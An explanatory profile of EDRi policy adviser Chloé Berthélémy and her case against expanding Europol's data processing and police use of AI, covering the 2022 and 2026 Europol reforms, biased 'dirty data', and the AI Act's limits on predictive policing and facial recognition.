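# Chloé Berthélémy on police AI, security exemptions and message scanning

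## Who is Chloé Berthélémy, and what does she argue?

Chloé Berthélémy is a senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than fifty organisations that campaign for rights and freedoms online. She works on EU law governing what personal data police forces may collect and keep, whom they may share it with, and what software they may run on it. She often focuses on Europol, the EU agency that supports national police forces by collecting, analysing and sharing data on serious cross-border crime. Her work on artificial intelligence stems largely from this focus, because the EU has wanted Europol to mine large datasets and train policing algorithms on the data it holds.

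In September 2021 EDRi's *Our Team* listed her as a policy adviser on law enforcement and data protection, including Europol and the EU's police and migration databases. By October 2023 she was signing articles as senior policy adviser. EDRi has since added migration to the fields she leads. It also says she has expertise in content moderation, which she applied to the EU's regulation on terrorist content online. Before joining EDRi she advocated for youth rights at European level. She holds a double master's degree in European affairs from Sciences Po Lille in France and Aston University in Britain. Her articles read like the work of someone trained in how the EU's institutions work. They focus on mandates, legal bases and who oversees whom, and rarely on how well a particular algorithm performs.

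### What EDRi is

Ten privacy and civil-liberties organisations from seven EU countries founded the EDRi network in Berlin on 8 June 2002, according to its first press release, *European Digital Rights launches* (2002). Its members now include Privacy International, Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Germany's Chaos Computer Club and Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe. Amnesty International and Oxfam are observers, so they can join discussions of EDRi's positions but don't have a full member's vote. Under the membership rules in EDRi's *Our Network*, all members have an equal voice in those positions and must follow strict policies on speaking in the network's name.

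EDRi is also listed as a lobby group in the EU's register of lobbyists. LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* reproduces the entry, which gives lobbying costs of between €300,000 and €399,999 for 2020 and the equivalent of 5.5 full-time lobbyists. Foundations pay for part of EDRi's work. The MacArthur Foundation, an American funder, has given it $1.02 million since 2022, according to the foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*. The money was for general running costs and a 2024 summit that brought civil-society groups together with EU leaders.

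### How an EU law is made, and where EDRi intervenes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes almost every EU law. Each proposal goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. Both may amend it in up to three rounds, called readings, and it becomes law only if they agree on the same wording. Representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission seek a compromise in informal meetings called trilogues, and each institution must then formally approve the result. More than 85% of laws pass by the end of the first reading or the start of the second, according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The first reading has no time limit, so a disputed proposal can stay open for years.

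Campaigners can try to influence the text at each of these stages, and EDRi's methods depend on the stage. The Commission consults governments, businesses, citizens and organisations before it drafts a law, according to the European Union's *How EU laws are made*. In September 2025, during one such consultation, EDRi and members of the Resist Europol coalition sent the Commission EDRi's *Consultation response to the European Commission's call for evidence* (2025), which objected to a new expansion of Europol's powers. The Commission proposed an expansion nine months later.

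Once a draft law exists, EDRi writes position papers for the people who will amend it. In June 2021, six months after an earlier Commission proposal on Europol, EDRi published *Recommendations on the revision of Europol's mandate* for the Parliament and the Council. EDRi's *Position papers* also include a guide to 1,840 amendments to a single proposal on EU data rules, in which EDRi analysed those that touched on privacy and data protection.

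Open letters tend to come shortly before a vote or negotiation, when the number and variety of signatories matter more than detail. Associations of doctors, lawyers and journalists joined internet providers and civil-society groups in asking the Parliament to reject a package on cross-border police access to electronic evidence. Sarah Chander, then Berthélémy's colleague, publicised the demands of 150 organisations shortly before trilogues began on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. In *All eyes on EU*, Chander (2023) asked for an accountability framework and for oversight of AI in law enforcement.

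The same demands appear in press statements and opinion articles for a wider public. Berthélémy has published in Euractiv, EUobserver and Euronews, all of which cover EU politics, and she and a colleague timed the Euronews article for the month before the European elections of June 2024. EDRi also works less publicly, including through meetings. Dimitar Zagorski of Wikimedia Europe, an EDRi member, told the MacArthur Foundation that working with EDRi sometimes gets his organisation meetings it could not get alone.

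The effect of this work is harder to establish. Claire Fernandez, Amber Sinha's predecessor as EDRi's executive director, told the same funder that the campaign for limits on harmful AI had been partially successful, "with a huge exception: law enforcement and migration control". Berthélémy leads EDRi's work in both fields.

### Her requests for documents

EU law gives the public a right to request documents from the EU institutions, and Berthélémy uses it regularly. AsktheEU, a site run by the Madrid group Access Info Europe, publishes requests and the replies. Its profile page *Chloé Berthélémy* listed 17 of her requests in January 2026, the earliest from 2020. The site labels seven as successful and six as partially successful. One body replied that it did not hold the information, Europol refused one request, and two were still open. Six of the 17 went to DG HOME, the Commission's home-affairs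 department, which drafts most of the laws she opposes. Four went to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees Europol's handling of personal data.

Berthélémy got some of these results by persisting. In October 2022 the EDPS told her that it held nothing matching her request about an inspection of Europol's work on EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted phone services that police had infiltrated. She tried again, and by June 2023 she had part of what she wanted. In May 2024 she obtained the Commission's written arguments in a case before the EU's Court of Justice about a French agency, HADOPI. EDRi's *Chloé Berthélémy*, the archive of articles filed under her name, includes an analysis of the ruling. The labels are a rough measure, since "partially successful" can describe a nearly complete document or a nearly blank one.

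She has also encouraged other people to file a different kind of request, for the personal data Europol holds on them. *How to request access to your personal data stored by Europol*, which she wrote with Statewatch researcher Romain Lanneau, provides a template that anyone can use. They present each request as a means of scrutiny as well as a personal right, because the answers help outsiders work out how much data Europol collects.

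### Europol and its supervisor

Europol's officers carry no guns, have no direct enforcement powers and go into the field only to support national authorities, who stay in charge. The agency therefore rejects the description of itself as a European FBI. It is important because it collects data from national forces and looks for connections that no single country could see. According to the European Union, it has about 100 criminal analysts, one of the largest concentrations of such expertise in the EU.

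The EDPS, which dates from 2004, is the independent authority that checks how EU institutions and bodies handle personal data, according to the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor*. Europol is among the agencies it supervises. A separate body, the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, provides political oversight of Europol and consists of members of the European Parliament and national parliaments.

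### Four claims

Berthélémy's case about police data has changed little since 2021. It consists of four claims.

*Police collect data on people with no link to crime.* Berthélémy (2021), in *How Europol's reform enables 'NSA-style' surveillance operations*, started from the EncroChat operation, in which French and Dutch police collected more than 100 million messages. When police break into a whole platform, she wrote, "everyone's data is accessed and analysed", including that of lawyers, doctors and journalists whose communications national law protects. National forces sometimes lack the tools to sort through so much material, so they send it to Europol, including the data of uninvolved people. In EUobserver's *Why your data might already be on a Europol list* (2023), she and Lanneau wrote that "you don't even have to commit a crime" to be on file with the police. They proposed that police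 share information case by case, and only about individuals accused of a serious crime, which would rule out most bulk transfers.

The Commission's 2020 proposal would have Europol train algorithms on operational data from national forces and non-EU countries. In *Europol inches closer to increasing its powers despite lacking accountability* (2021), an article she signed for EDRi, Berthélémy replied that such algorithms "will likely perpetuate pre-existing police biases". The reasoning is that police records show whom officers chose to stop and investigate as well as who broke the law. If officers have watched one group more closely than others, that group appears more often in the records, and software trained on them will tend to treat its members as more suspicious. Her Euractiv article adds that data mining means giving priority to certain characteristics, and that "racialised assumptions"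 can guide which ones are chosen even where the records are sound. Her 2021 claim was a prediction, since Europol had not yet built the tools.

Berthélémy argues that lawmakers legalise unlawful practice after the fact. In 2020 the EDPS found that Europol was processing data beyond its mandate, and the Commission then proposed to widen the mandate. In EDRi's article, Berthélémy describes this as "legalising what has been unlawful until now for good reasons". Part of her objection is to the timing. Legislators are entitled to loosen a rule they come to think too tight, but the proposal came before the first evaluation of the existing rules, planned for 2022, so nobody could yet say whether those rules were hindering Europol. She made the same complaint about the next large reform in Protect Not Surveil's coalition press release, *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates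 surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), accusing the Commission of "once again rewarding Europol's misconduct".

Berthélémy argued that the Commission's 2020 proposal would expand what Europol could do "without the corresponding reinforcement of oversight mechanisms". She gave two reasons for thinking the existing checks were weak. The first is that the parliamentary scrutiny group cannot see sensitive information about the agency's daily work. The second is that the EDPS opened its investigation only after Europol had itself reported "serious compliance issues" in April 2019, which she took as a sign of how powerless its watchdogs were. The second reason is less secure, because a defender of the agency could say that compliance worked as it should, since Europol noticed a problem and reported it, and the supervisor investigated.

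Some of Berthélémy's claims could fail without undermining the others. Proof that Europol's software is accurate and treats every group alike would answer only part of her case, because her objections to late legalisation and weak oversight would still apply. A stronger supervisor would not by itself stop police from gathering data on uninvolved people, and might only make the practice more orderly.

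In 2024 she extended the argument from policing to how the Commission drafts laws on it. In *It's time for a heart-to-heart about the EU's surveillance agenda*, she and Viktoria Tomova, then a communications officer at EDRi, accused DG HOME of favouring technology companies over digital-rights groups while preparing a law that could require the scanning of private messages. They asked for stricter rules on corporate lobbying and a formal seat for civil society in EU digital policymaking.

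Berthélémy writes like a campaigner, calling Europol a "rogue agency" and a "data black hole" and the danger ahead "Orwellian". The demands in her signed articles are milder. She asks for strict legal limits and stronger scrutiny, not for the agency to be abolished, and her June 2021 article ends with a promise that EDRi will work to ensure that Europol can fulfil its missions within the law.

### Who speaks for EDRi on what

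Berthélémy is often mentioned in connection with campaigns that other people ran. EDRi divides its work by subject, and the division has changed as staff joined and left.

| Subject | September 2021 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Europol, police databases, cross-border access to data | Chloé Berthélémy | Chloé Berthélémy |
| Artificial intelligence | Sarah Chander | Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun; Ella Jakubowska has AI Act expertise |
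| Facial recognition and other biometrics | Ella Jakubowska | Ella Jakubowska, now head of policy |
| Child sexual abuse material online | Diego Naranjo | Simeon de Brouwer; Ella Jakubowska has expertise |

During the AI Act negotiations, Chander and Jakubowska often spoke publicly for EDRi. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, given around the network's twentieth anniversary, Chander named bans on predictive policing and on certain uses of AI in migration as high priorities. Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to estimate who will commit a crime or where crime will happen. Jakubowska's priority was a ban on biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public spaces. She was also working on the CSA Regulation, the law proposed in 2022 against online child sexual abuse, which opponents call "chat control". Fair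 Trials, a criminal-justice organisation outside EDRi, says in *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems* that it first called for a ban in 2021 and led that campaign, alongside EDRi and more than fifty other groups.

EDRi's position on AI is not Berthélémy's alone, and not every EDRi text about the police is hers. *The EU's own 'Snowden Scandal'* (2022), published by EDRi, deals with Europol's data mining, which is her subject, and makes several of her points, but the law professor Douwe Korff wrote it. The archive under her name also mixes opinion articles with network statements and an open letter. A position paper records what the network was willing to endorse, which may be bolder or more cautious than what any one adviser thinks.

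Coalition statements need the most care, because a single text can contain arguments from several people. The 2026 press release from Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of rights groups that campaigns against surveillance technology in policing and migration, quotes three people. Berthélémy attacks the reward for unlawful data practices. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now objects to the role of surveillance and cloud companies. Chander, by then director of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, argues that the money should go to welfare services instead, a claim Berthélémy does not make in her quotation.

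## Why does she oppose more data and algorithms for Europol and border authorities?

Europol may keep personal data only on the kinds of people listed in an annex to its 2016 regulation: convicted criminals, suspects, people whom police expect to offend, their contacts and associates, victims, witnesses and informants. When the EDPS examined Europol's handling of large datasets in 2020, it found that national police forces were sending material that went well beyond this list, including data on people with no connection to crime. EDRi's June 2021 position paper records the further findings that Europol was using such data to test and develop algorithms, and letting national investigators help with the analysis, both without a clear legal basis.

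The problem arose from how police now gather evidence. A suspect's phone can hold messages from relatives, customers and a doctor as well as accomplices, and nobody can tell which category each person belongs in until someone has sorted the data. In its annual report for 2019, Europol wrote that "big data dumps of multiple terabytes per investigation" were becoming standard. Under the 2016 rules, it could not legally keep data on people outside the listed categories, even if the data was useful.

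In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to delete a huge store of data that it had received from national forces over six years, according to The Verge's *Europol ordered to delete petabytes of data not clearly linked to crime*. Europol could still keep data, but only if it assigned the people in the data to a category, as Alexandersson (2026) explains in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* on the Swedish internet-freedom site Femte juli.

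### The 2022 reform and the court case

The Parliament approved a new mandate for Europol on 4 May 2022, four months after the order. The reform allowed Europol to analyse large datasets, and its transitional rules let the agency keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions. EDRi, Fair Trials and 16 other organisations had asked members of the Parliament to vote against the reform. EDRi warned in a press release, which appears in EUbusiness' *Europol’s ever-increasing mandate* (2022), that the reform would "annul the EDPS order".

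The EDPS published its own criticism on 27 June 2022, the day the reform appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor remains highly critical of Europol’s new rules*. It then took the Parliament and the Council to court. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the EDPS asked the judges to scrap the rules that retroactively legalised Europol's data processing, arguing that they undermined its own authority.

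In November 2026 the Court of Justice rejected the case without deciding whether the rules were lawful. The EDPS, unlike the EU's institutions, had to show that the law directly affected its own legal position. The Court held that the EDPS had not shown this, because its formal powers remained intact. Alexandersson objects that the EDPS was complaining that legislators had made an existing order useless, not that they had reduced its formal powers. The ruling did not test Berthélémy's charge of legalisation after the fact, but it supports her view that oversight is weak, since the EDPS could not get a court to consider whether legislators may override its orders.

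### Her case against bulk analysis

The Commission's December 2020 proposal, which led to the 2022 reform, offered Europol two ways to handle unsorted data. One was "pre-analysis", which would let Europol hold a dataset for up to a year, or longer in justified cases, to work out whose data it contained and then delete whatever fell outside the permitted categories. EDRi conceded that this sorting, taken alone, could help Europol obey its rules. But it objected that national police who can send everything to Europol have less reason to limit what they collect, and that data mining can then pick out people nobody had suspected. EDRi argued that EU case law requires a link between the data and the purpose at the moment of collection, and that deleting data later therefore cannot make indiscriminate collection lawful.

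The Commission and EDRi both cited the EncroChat operation of 2020. The Commission presented it as proof that Europol needed to process large datasets, because the network had users across the EU and Europol's analysis got the information to the right countries. The French authorities estimated that at least 90% of EncroChat's clients had links to organised crime, but EDRi calculated that even on that figure, police might have breached the privacy of up to 6,000 other users. It added that police could not have known the proportion beforehand, because the network was highly anonymous.

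EDRi also warned that some countries may have received evidence through Europol that their own police could not legally have collected. A police force could even seek out a country with looser rules, have the hacking done there and receive the results through Europol. In Sweden, an appeal court found "ambiguities" in EncroChat evidence and overturned a conviction that relied on it.

If the 90% estimate is roughly right, the EncroChat operation was much better targeted than mass interception of an ordinary messaging service, which weakens Berthélémy's comparison with the US National Security Agency. The comparison has more force as a warning about where the method might lead. Her June 2021 article placed EncroChat in a series with Sky ECC, where police gained access to as many as a billion messages, and ANOM, a messaging platform that the FBI built to spy on its users. EDRi found no limit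 in the Commission's proposal on which bulk datasets Europol could pre-analyse.

The other route was an exception for "large and complex" datasets. Europol could analyse and store them for a specific criminal investigation even if they included data on people outside the permitted categories, and could keep them until the court proceedings ended. Europol itself would judge whether this was necessary. EDRi found it "hard to imagine" that the agency would rule against its own operational interests, and predicted that the exception would become routine. EDRi wanted to keep the old limits and have Europol stop processing when it found data it could not lawfully hold, tell the sender and promptly delete the dataset.

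EDRi was right about frequency. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission describes large-scale data processing as one of several tasks that are "no longer exceptional requirements". The Commission treats this as a reason to loosen the rules further. It also cites its own report on the 2022 reform, in which it found no evidence of negative effects on fundamental rights and credited the safeguards. That finding would carry more weight if people generally knew when Europol held their data, since people won't complain about a file they don't know exists.

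### Training algorithms on police data

The 2020 proposal attached some protections to the training of algorithms on operational data. Europol's executive director had to approve each project, staff had to keep the research data apart from operational files, and nobody could use a project to make decisions about the people in its data. EDRi pointed out that once the project ended, police could still apply the finished algorithm to other members of the same group, and that it might carry over any bias in the training data. EDRi therefore wanted the ban on such decisions to cover later uses of the algorithm too.

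Berthélémy calls the underlying problem "dirty data", a term EDRi took from *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, a 2019 paper by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford. It covers police data distorted by prejudice or produced by corrupt or unlawful police work. In May 2022, according to EUbusiness, she warned that such data would lead Europol's technologies to target "certain socioeconomic, racial or ethnic groups" too heavily.

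A made-up example shows how the distortion can sustain itself. Districts A and B each have 100 offences a year. Police have 30 patrols and send 20 to A and 10 to B. Each patrol detects 1% of the offences in its district, so police record 20 offences in A and 10 in B. Software then assigns next year's patrols in proportion to these records, so A again gets 20 and B gets 10. The 2:1 gap continues year after year even though both districts have the same number of offences, and each year's records seem to confirm that the allocation was correct.

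The same rule exaggerates real differences. Suppose B actually has 200 offences and A has 100. In the first year police record 20 in each, because B has twice the crime but half the patrols. The software then gives each district 15 patrols, which record 15 offences in A and 30 in B. In the third year A gets 10 patrols and B gets 20, and they record 10 offences in A and 40 in B. Recorded crime is now four times as high in B as in A, although B has only twice as many offences.

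These results depend on the strong assumptions that police learn of offences only by patrolling, that patrols deter nobody, and that records alone decide where patrols go. Better data can break the loop. If analysts divide recorded offences by the number of patrols, both districts in the original example have one offence per patrol, and each gets 15 patrols. Victim reports also help. If victims report another 40 offences in each district, the totals become 60 and 50, the next split is about 16 patrols to 14, and the gap closes over the following years. Victim reports work only if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police, and they do little for offences such as drug dealing, which rarely have a victim who reports them.

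Europol doesn't send out patrols, so the example applies to it only by analogy. The nearest equivalent is how national forces choose which networks and communities to investigate, since those choices determine what reaches Europol's files. EDRi admitted to a "gap of understanding" about how far national policing shapes Europol's analysis. The EDPS had warned in 2020 of "increased bias" in that analysis. The mechanism is plausible, but neither EDRi nor the EDPS estimated how much harm it does at Europol.

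The Commission argued in 2020 that tools built in Europe would carry less risk of bias than those developed elsewhere, on different data and under different rules. EDRi replied that European police discriminate too, so building tools in Europe would do little to prevent bias. EDRi also objected that the new mandate would let Europol develop predictive policing, which the AI Act later partly banned.

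### Migrants' data

Berthélémy has extended her criticism to Eurodac, the EU's database of fingerprints from asylum seekers and people who cross its borders irregularly. The EU expanded it in 2024, adding facial images and lowering the minimum age for taking biometric data from 14 to six. Police can search Eurodac when they investigate serious crime, although people are in it because they sought protection or crossed a border. As a result, police can match a fingerprint from a crime scene to someone in Eurodac, but not to a citizen whose prints are in no database.

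In November 2023 the European Commission proposed a law on migrant smuggling that would strengthen national authorities' duty to share information, including biometric data, with Europol. Europol's centre against migrant smuggling would also exchange personal information with countries outside the EU. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called the lack of a human-rights impact assessment "deeply worrying" because the data is sensitive and the people concerned are vulnerable, Biometric Update reported.

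More than 120 organisations asked the Parliament to reject the law, according to Protect Not Surveil, which sees it as an expansion of mass surveillance under the pretext of fighting smugglers. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) records the Parliament's first-reading vote in November 2025, and the law passed that year. The European Commission describes it as a "targeted amendment" for specific operational needs. Smuggling networks cross borders, so Europol has a reason to be involved. The missing assessment is harder to defend, because without one legislators had little basis for judging whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

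### The proposal of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Europol's founding regulation. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*, the plan would double the agency's staff. It would also create a "police shared data space", where investigators from several countries could analyse data together on Europol's cloud infrastructure. Europol could develop and host AI tools for national forces, and test them in a secure environment.

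Companies and national police could also exchange information through Europol's systems, and Europol would receive a copy whenever the crime fell within its remit. In 2021, EDRi opposed direct data-sharing between companies and Europol. It argued that a company should not have to decide whether a transfer is lawful, and that a court or an independent authority should check requests first.

Berthélémy said the reform "continues its transformation into a data black hole", a metaphor she had already used for the 2022 reform. Protect Not Surveil makes more specific claims in its statement, and the Commission's explanation of its own text partly supports them.

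| Coalition's description | Commission's explanation |
|---|---|
| National police information goes to Europol automatically and systematically | Automated sharing would replace manual handling, but the sender would still control how Europol uses the data and who can see it |
| Europol may process data "indiscriminately", whoever it concerns | Europol must sort people into categories "as far as possible" and may process other people's data where necessary and proportionate |
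| Europol may start sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if it considers the work urgent | Europol may start in urgent cases, but must notify the EDPS first and consult it afterwards |
| The EDPS has no part when Europol departs from its own rules | Europol would inform its internal data protection officer, and the EDPS would remain its supervisor |

"Indiscriminately" is too strong, since Europol would have to show necessity, keep uncategorised data separate and delete it once it had served its purpose. But the coalition is right on the main point. The European Commission itself calls the change a "fundamental shift", because processing data on people outside the list would no longer be an exception. The Commission also says the proposal adds no new categories of personal data. That may be true, but Europol could hold the existing categories of data on more people.

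The coalition's figure of €3 billion should also be treated with caution. Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech-backed expansion of Europol policing agency* gives a similar sum, in dollars, as Europol's total funding after it doubles. The Commission estimates the additional cost at about €1.05 billion for the EU and another €590 million for national governments over the first seven years. Europol's share depends on negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

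### Systems outside the rules

The proposal came weeks after reports that Europol had already been working outside its legal framework. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) recounts how former officials told journalists in May 2026 that the agency had run "shadow systems" for years. These systems sat outside Europol's main IT environment and so escaped its data-protection and design requirements. The legal group Front-LEX has filed a complaint seeking to make the EDPS ban them. According to Computer Weekly, some members of the Parliament wanted to pause the expansion of Europol's mandate while the allegations were investigated.

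One of the systems, the Computer Forensics Network, reportedly held phone records, financial transactions, location data and identity documents, including those of people police had never suspected of a crime. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that internal documents described weak password management and poor logging of administrators' activity. Without reliable logs, nobody can establish who opened a file or whether they changed it. By November the EDPS had opened a fact-finding inquiry into this network and an internal analysis tool called the Pressure Cooker, but it had not concluded that Europol committed new violations. Europol rejects the allegations as a misrepresentation. It says that it had itself brought the compliance of its systems to the EDPS's attention and is moving to a new forensic environment.

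The coalition claims that the 2026 proposal would legalise several of these systems. The Commission presents the same provisions as a safeguard because they would set rules on access, logging and storage, where the law now has few. The two accounts are compatible, because regulated systems are easier to supervise than hidden ones, but regulating them also makes permanent a practice that Europol began without legislators' consent.

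The same reports matter for Europol's AI work because the proposal would give the agency more money and freedom to build tools from its data. Under the 2022 rules, Europol could suggest themes for Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, but could not bid for projects. Statewatch notes that the new text would let it take part in the fund, which has a budget of €175 billion for 2028–2034. Developers would need prior authorisation and would work in isolated environments. These safeguards would not apply to developing or deploying existing tools whose nature, scope and purpose stayed the same, and this exemption could be wide if Europol interprets it generously.

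### What the Commission and police want

The Commission argues that criminal networks operate in several countries at once, while each national force sees only the part on its own territory. Europol can find links between cases only if it receives the data, and some countries share more than others. National police chiefs have called for a "more robust and operational Europol". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for security, argued that the changes would help Europe respond faster to crime, including online crime.

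The European Commission's practical complaint is that most of the datasets Europol receives have no structure, and that fitting each person into a category takes a great deal of work and is sometimes impossible. A name that seems irrelevant today may become important when another country opens a case. The Commission also blames the duty to consult the EDPS beforehand for delays in deploying new tools. It stresses that Europol would gain no coercive powers and that other EU bodies already work under the more flexible rule on categories.

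This is a good argument for giving Europol time to sort the data it receives, but a weaker one for keeping data on people who turn out to have no known link to crime, because almost anyone's data might become relevant one day. Berthélémy and the Commission disagree most deeply about when a link must be shown. She wants police to show one before they share a person's data, while the Commission expects some links to emerge only after Europol has analysed the data.

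Her older objection about reform before evaluation is now somewhat weaker, because the Commission has carried out an evaluation covering 2017 to 2024, although it did so in parallel with its assessment of the reform. According to the memorandum, the Commission's internal quality reviewers gave that assessment a positive opinion. The opinion was in fact "positive with reservations", as the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) shows, and the reviewers had asked for improvements, including stronger evidence.

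The EDPS issued its opinion on the proposal in August 2026. It supports a stronger Europol but objects that the agency could process data on people with no established link to an investigation for a long, unspecified period, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026). The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, asked for tighter limits on purposes and storage, and for clear criteria for when processing is necessary. His criticism is similar to Berthélémy's, but he does not conclude, as she does, that the reform rewards misconduct.

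Wannes Bellaert, who researches Europol at Ghent University, takes a similar view in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (2026). Bellaert thinks a "European FBI" is still far off, but finds that the Commission has extended Europol's powers without closing known gaps in its accountability. The greater role for Europol's internal data protection officer may not close them. In *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found problems with the role and resources of data protection officers in national police forces.

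The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* records that the proposal is now going through the ordinary legislative procedure. In November 2026, the expansion was still under consideration in Brussels while the EDPS was examining the systems Europol already had.

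## What may police and security agencies still do under Europe's AI rules?

In May 2022, when Berthélémy warned that dirty data would skew Europol's software, EDRi was already asking legislators to use the AI Act to ban predictive policing by every police force in the EU. Organisations signed the campaign's joint statements, and Berthélémy's name is on none of them. The arguments for the ban are therefore those of EDRi and its allies, even where they repeat points she had made about Europol.

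Fair Trials and EDRi coordinated the first big joint statement, which 45 organisations signed in March 2022. Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* lists Human Rights Watch and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe among them. The signatories wanted to outlaw software that police and courts use to predict offending by individuals or groups, or in particular areas. They made a stronger claim about dirty data than Berthélémy did, writing that discrimination is so ingrained in policing that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". That is too sweeping, since analysts can correct for some distortions, for example by allowing for how many patrols each district had.

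Their argument from the presumption of innocence applies however good the data is, because software that labels someone a likely offender exposes that person to searches, questioning or detention before they have done anything. The argument is strongest against arrests and sentences, and weaker against decisions about where to send a patrol.

The Parliament voted for a ban in June 2023. That September, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations and academics urged the negotiators to outlaw every form of predictive policing, including systems that target locations, in a statement published as Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*. Governments resisted. The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) report in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation for the journalism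 group Investigate Europe, that one official recalled the negotiators only reached the bans at six in the morning. The negotiators agreed on a partial ban, which Fair Trials called "significantly weaker" than the Parliament's version.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans AI that assesses how likely a person is to commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling that person or on judging their personality traits and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that this human assessment must already rest on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

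The Act bans police from scoring residents as future burglars based only on their age, address and debts. It does allow a detective to use software to help judge whether a person whose fingerprint was found at a burglary took part in it. A case is harder to classify if the force adds one old arrest to each resident's profile. The software's maker could argue that the score no longer rests solely on profiling, but a court could answer that an old arrest is just another part of the profile.

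The final text allows predictive policing only when an officer oversees it and the officer's assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime. Maggiore and colleagues leave out the second condition when they write that the text allows predictive policing as long as humans oversee it.

Software that predicts where crime will happen falls outside the ban because it scores streets, not people. A program that sends patrols wherever police recorded the most crime last year therefore remains legal, even if it keeps sending them back to the same district for no good reason. There is a case for treating it differently from software that scores people, since a map doesn't name anyone as a suspect and police have always had to decide where to patrol. But people in a "high-risk" street can face more identity checks and searches because of the map, and they have no individual score to contest.

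### Systems already in use

Place-based predictive policing systems are common. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), written for Statewatch, draws on research by partner groups in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain and found that police in all four countries use or have used them. Some systems use past crime records to produce a heat map of predicted "hotspots". Others rate a place by its surroundings, such as street lighting, metro stations, fast-food outlets, benches and schools. According to Maggiore and colleagues, Spain and the Netherlands are the only EU countries that admit to using predictive policing, so official admissions are a poor guide to how widespread it is.

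Ferris and Lyall also describe tools that estimate a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. Courts and prisons use some of them, and the results can influence how long someone is locked up. Colonel Patrick Perrot, who coordinates AI for France's Gendarmerie, favours such methods and says that a scientific approach helps police understand and prepare for future developments. But Ferris and Lyall argue that the underlying records are skewed, citing the French human-rights ombudsman's finding that police are 20 times more likely to stop young men perceived as Black or Arab than the rest of the population.

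Ferris and Lyall write that most of the automated systems that European police and criminal-justice authorities use rely on classic statistical methods and are not AI under the Act's definition. If so, even the ban that EDRi wanted would have left much of this software in use. Data-protection law covers more of the software, because it applies to personal data whatever method is used to process it. Ferris and Lyall want the systems prohibited whether or not they count as AI.

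### Faces and emotions

The Act treats remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, differently depending on whether police do it live or from recordings.

Police may use live identification in public places only for listed purposes. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list has 16 crimes, including environmental crime. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, although police may start before approval in urgent cases. The country must also have a law that permits such use.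 Companies may still sell the technology because the ban covers only its use.

The rules for recordings are looser. Police need approval to search footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, but they can ask for it up to 48 hours late, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. For example, the Act does not require a detective who has footage of a robber but no name to get approval to run the face against a database.

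Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian group affiliated with EDRi, calls the distinction between live and recorded footage "arbitrary". In EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), it warns that police could identify protesters from recordings without suspecting them of a crime. The Act doesn't allow this, because each search must be strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. But the group is right that a recording can reveal who attended a march just as well as a live camera can, and the rule on recordings doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

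In 2025 Hungary made taking part in Pride events an offence and enabled police to use facial recognition on participants. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* considers this a possible breach of Article 5, which restricts live identification. The case against Hungary looks strong, because attending a march is not among the 16 listed crimes. Three rights groups urged the Commission to begin proceedings. Hungary had not invoked national security, so the difficulty in this case was getting the ban enforced rather than a gap in it.

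Emotion recognition software tries to infer feelings from faces, voices or other bodily signals. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, but police and border authorities may use it on the public. Protect Not Surveil objects, in EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, that this leaves room for AI "lie detectors" at borders. Denmark argued during the negotiations that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. That test misses the harm to a frightened traveller whom the software mistakes for a liar, even if it misreads every nationality equally often.

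### Borders, registers and deadlines

The ban on individual predictions concerns crime, so it generally doesn't cover software that estimates whether a visa applicant will overstay. Protect Not Surveil had asked for bans on such assessments in migration and on forecasts that authorities use to stop people from reaching the EU, but it got neither. It adds that forecasting tools and fingerprint scanners are not on the list of high-risk systems, whose makers and users have to meet extra duties. The Act also doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that it bans in the EU.

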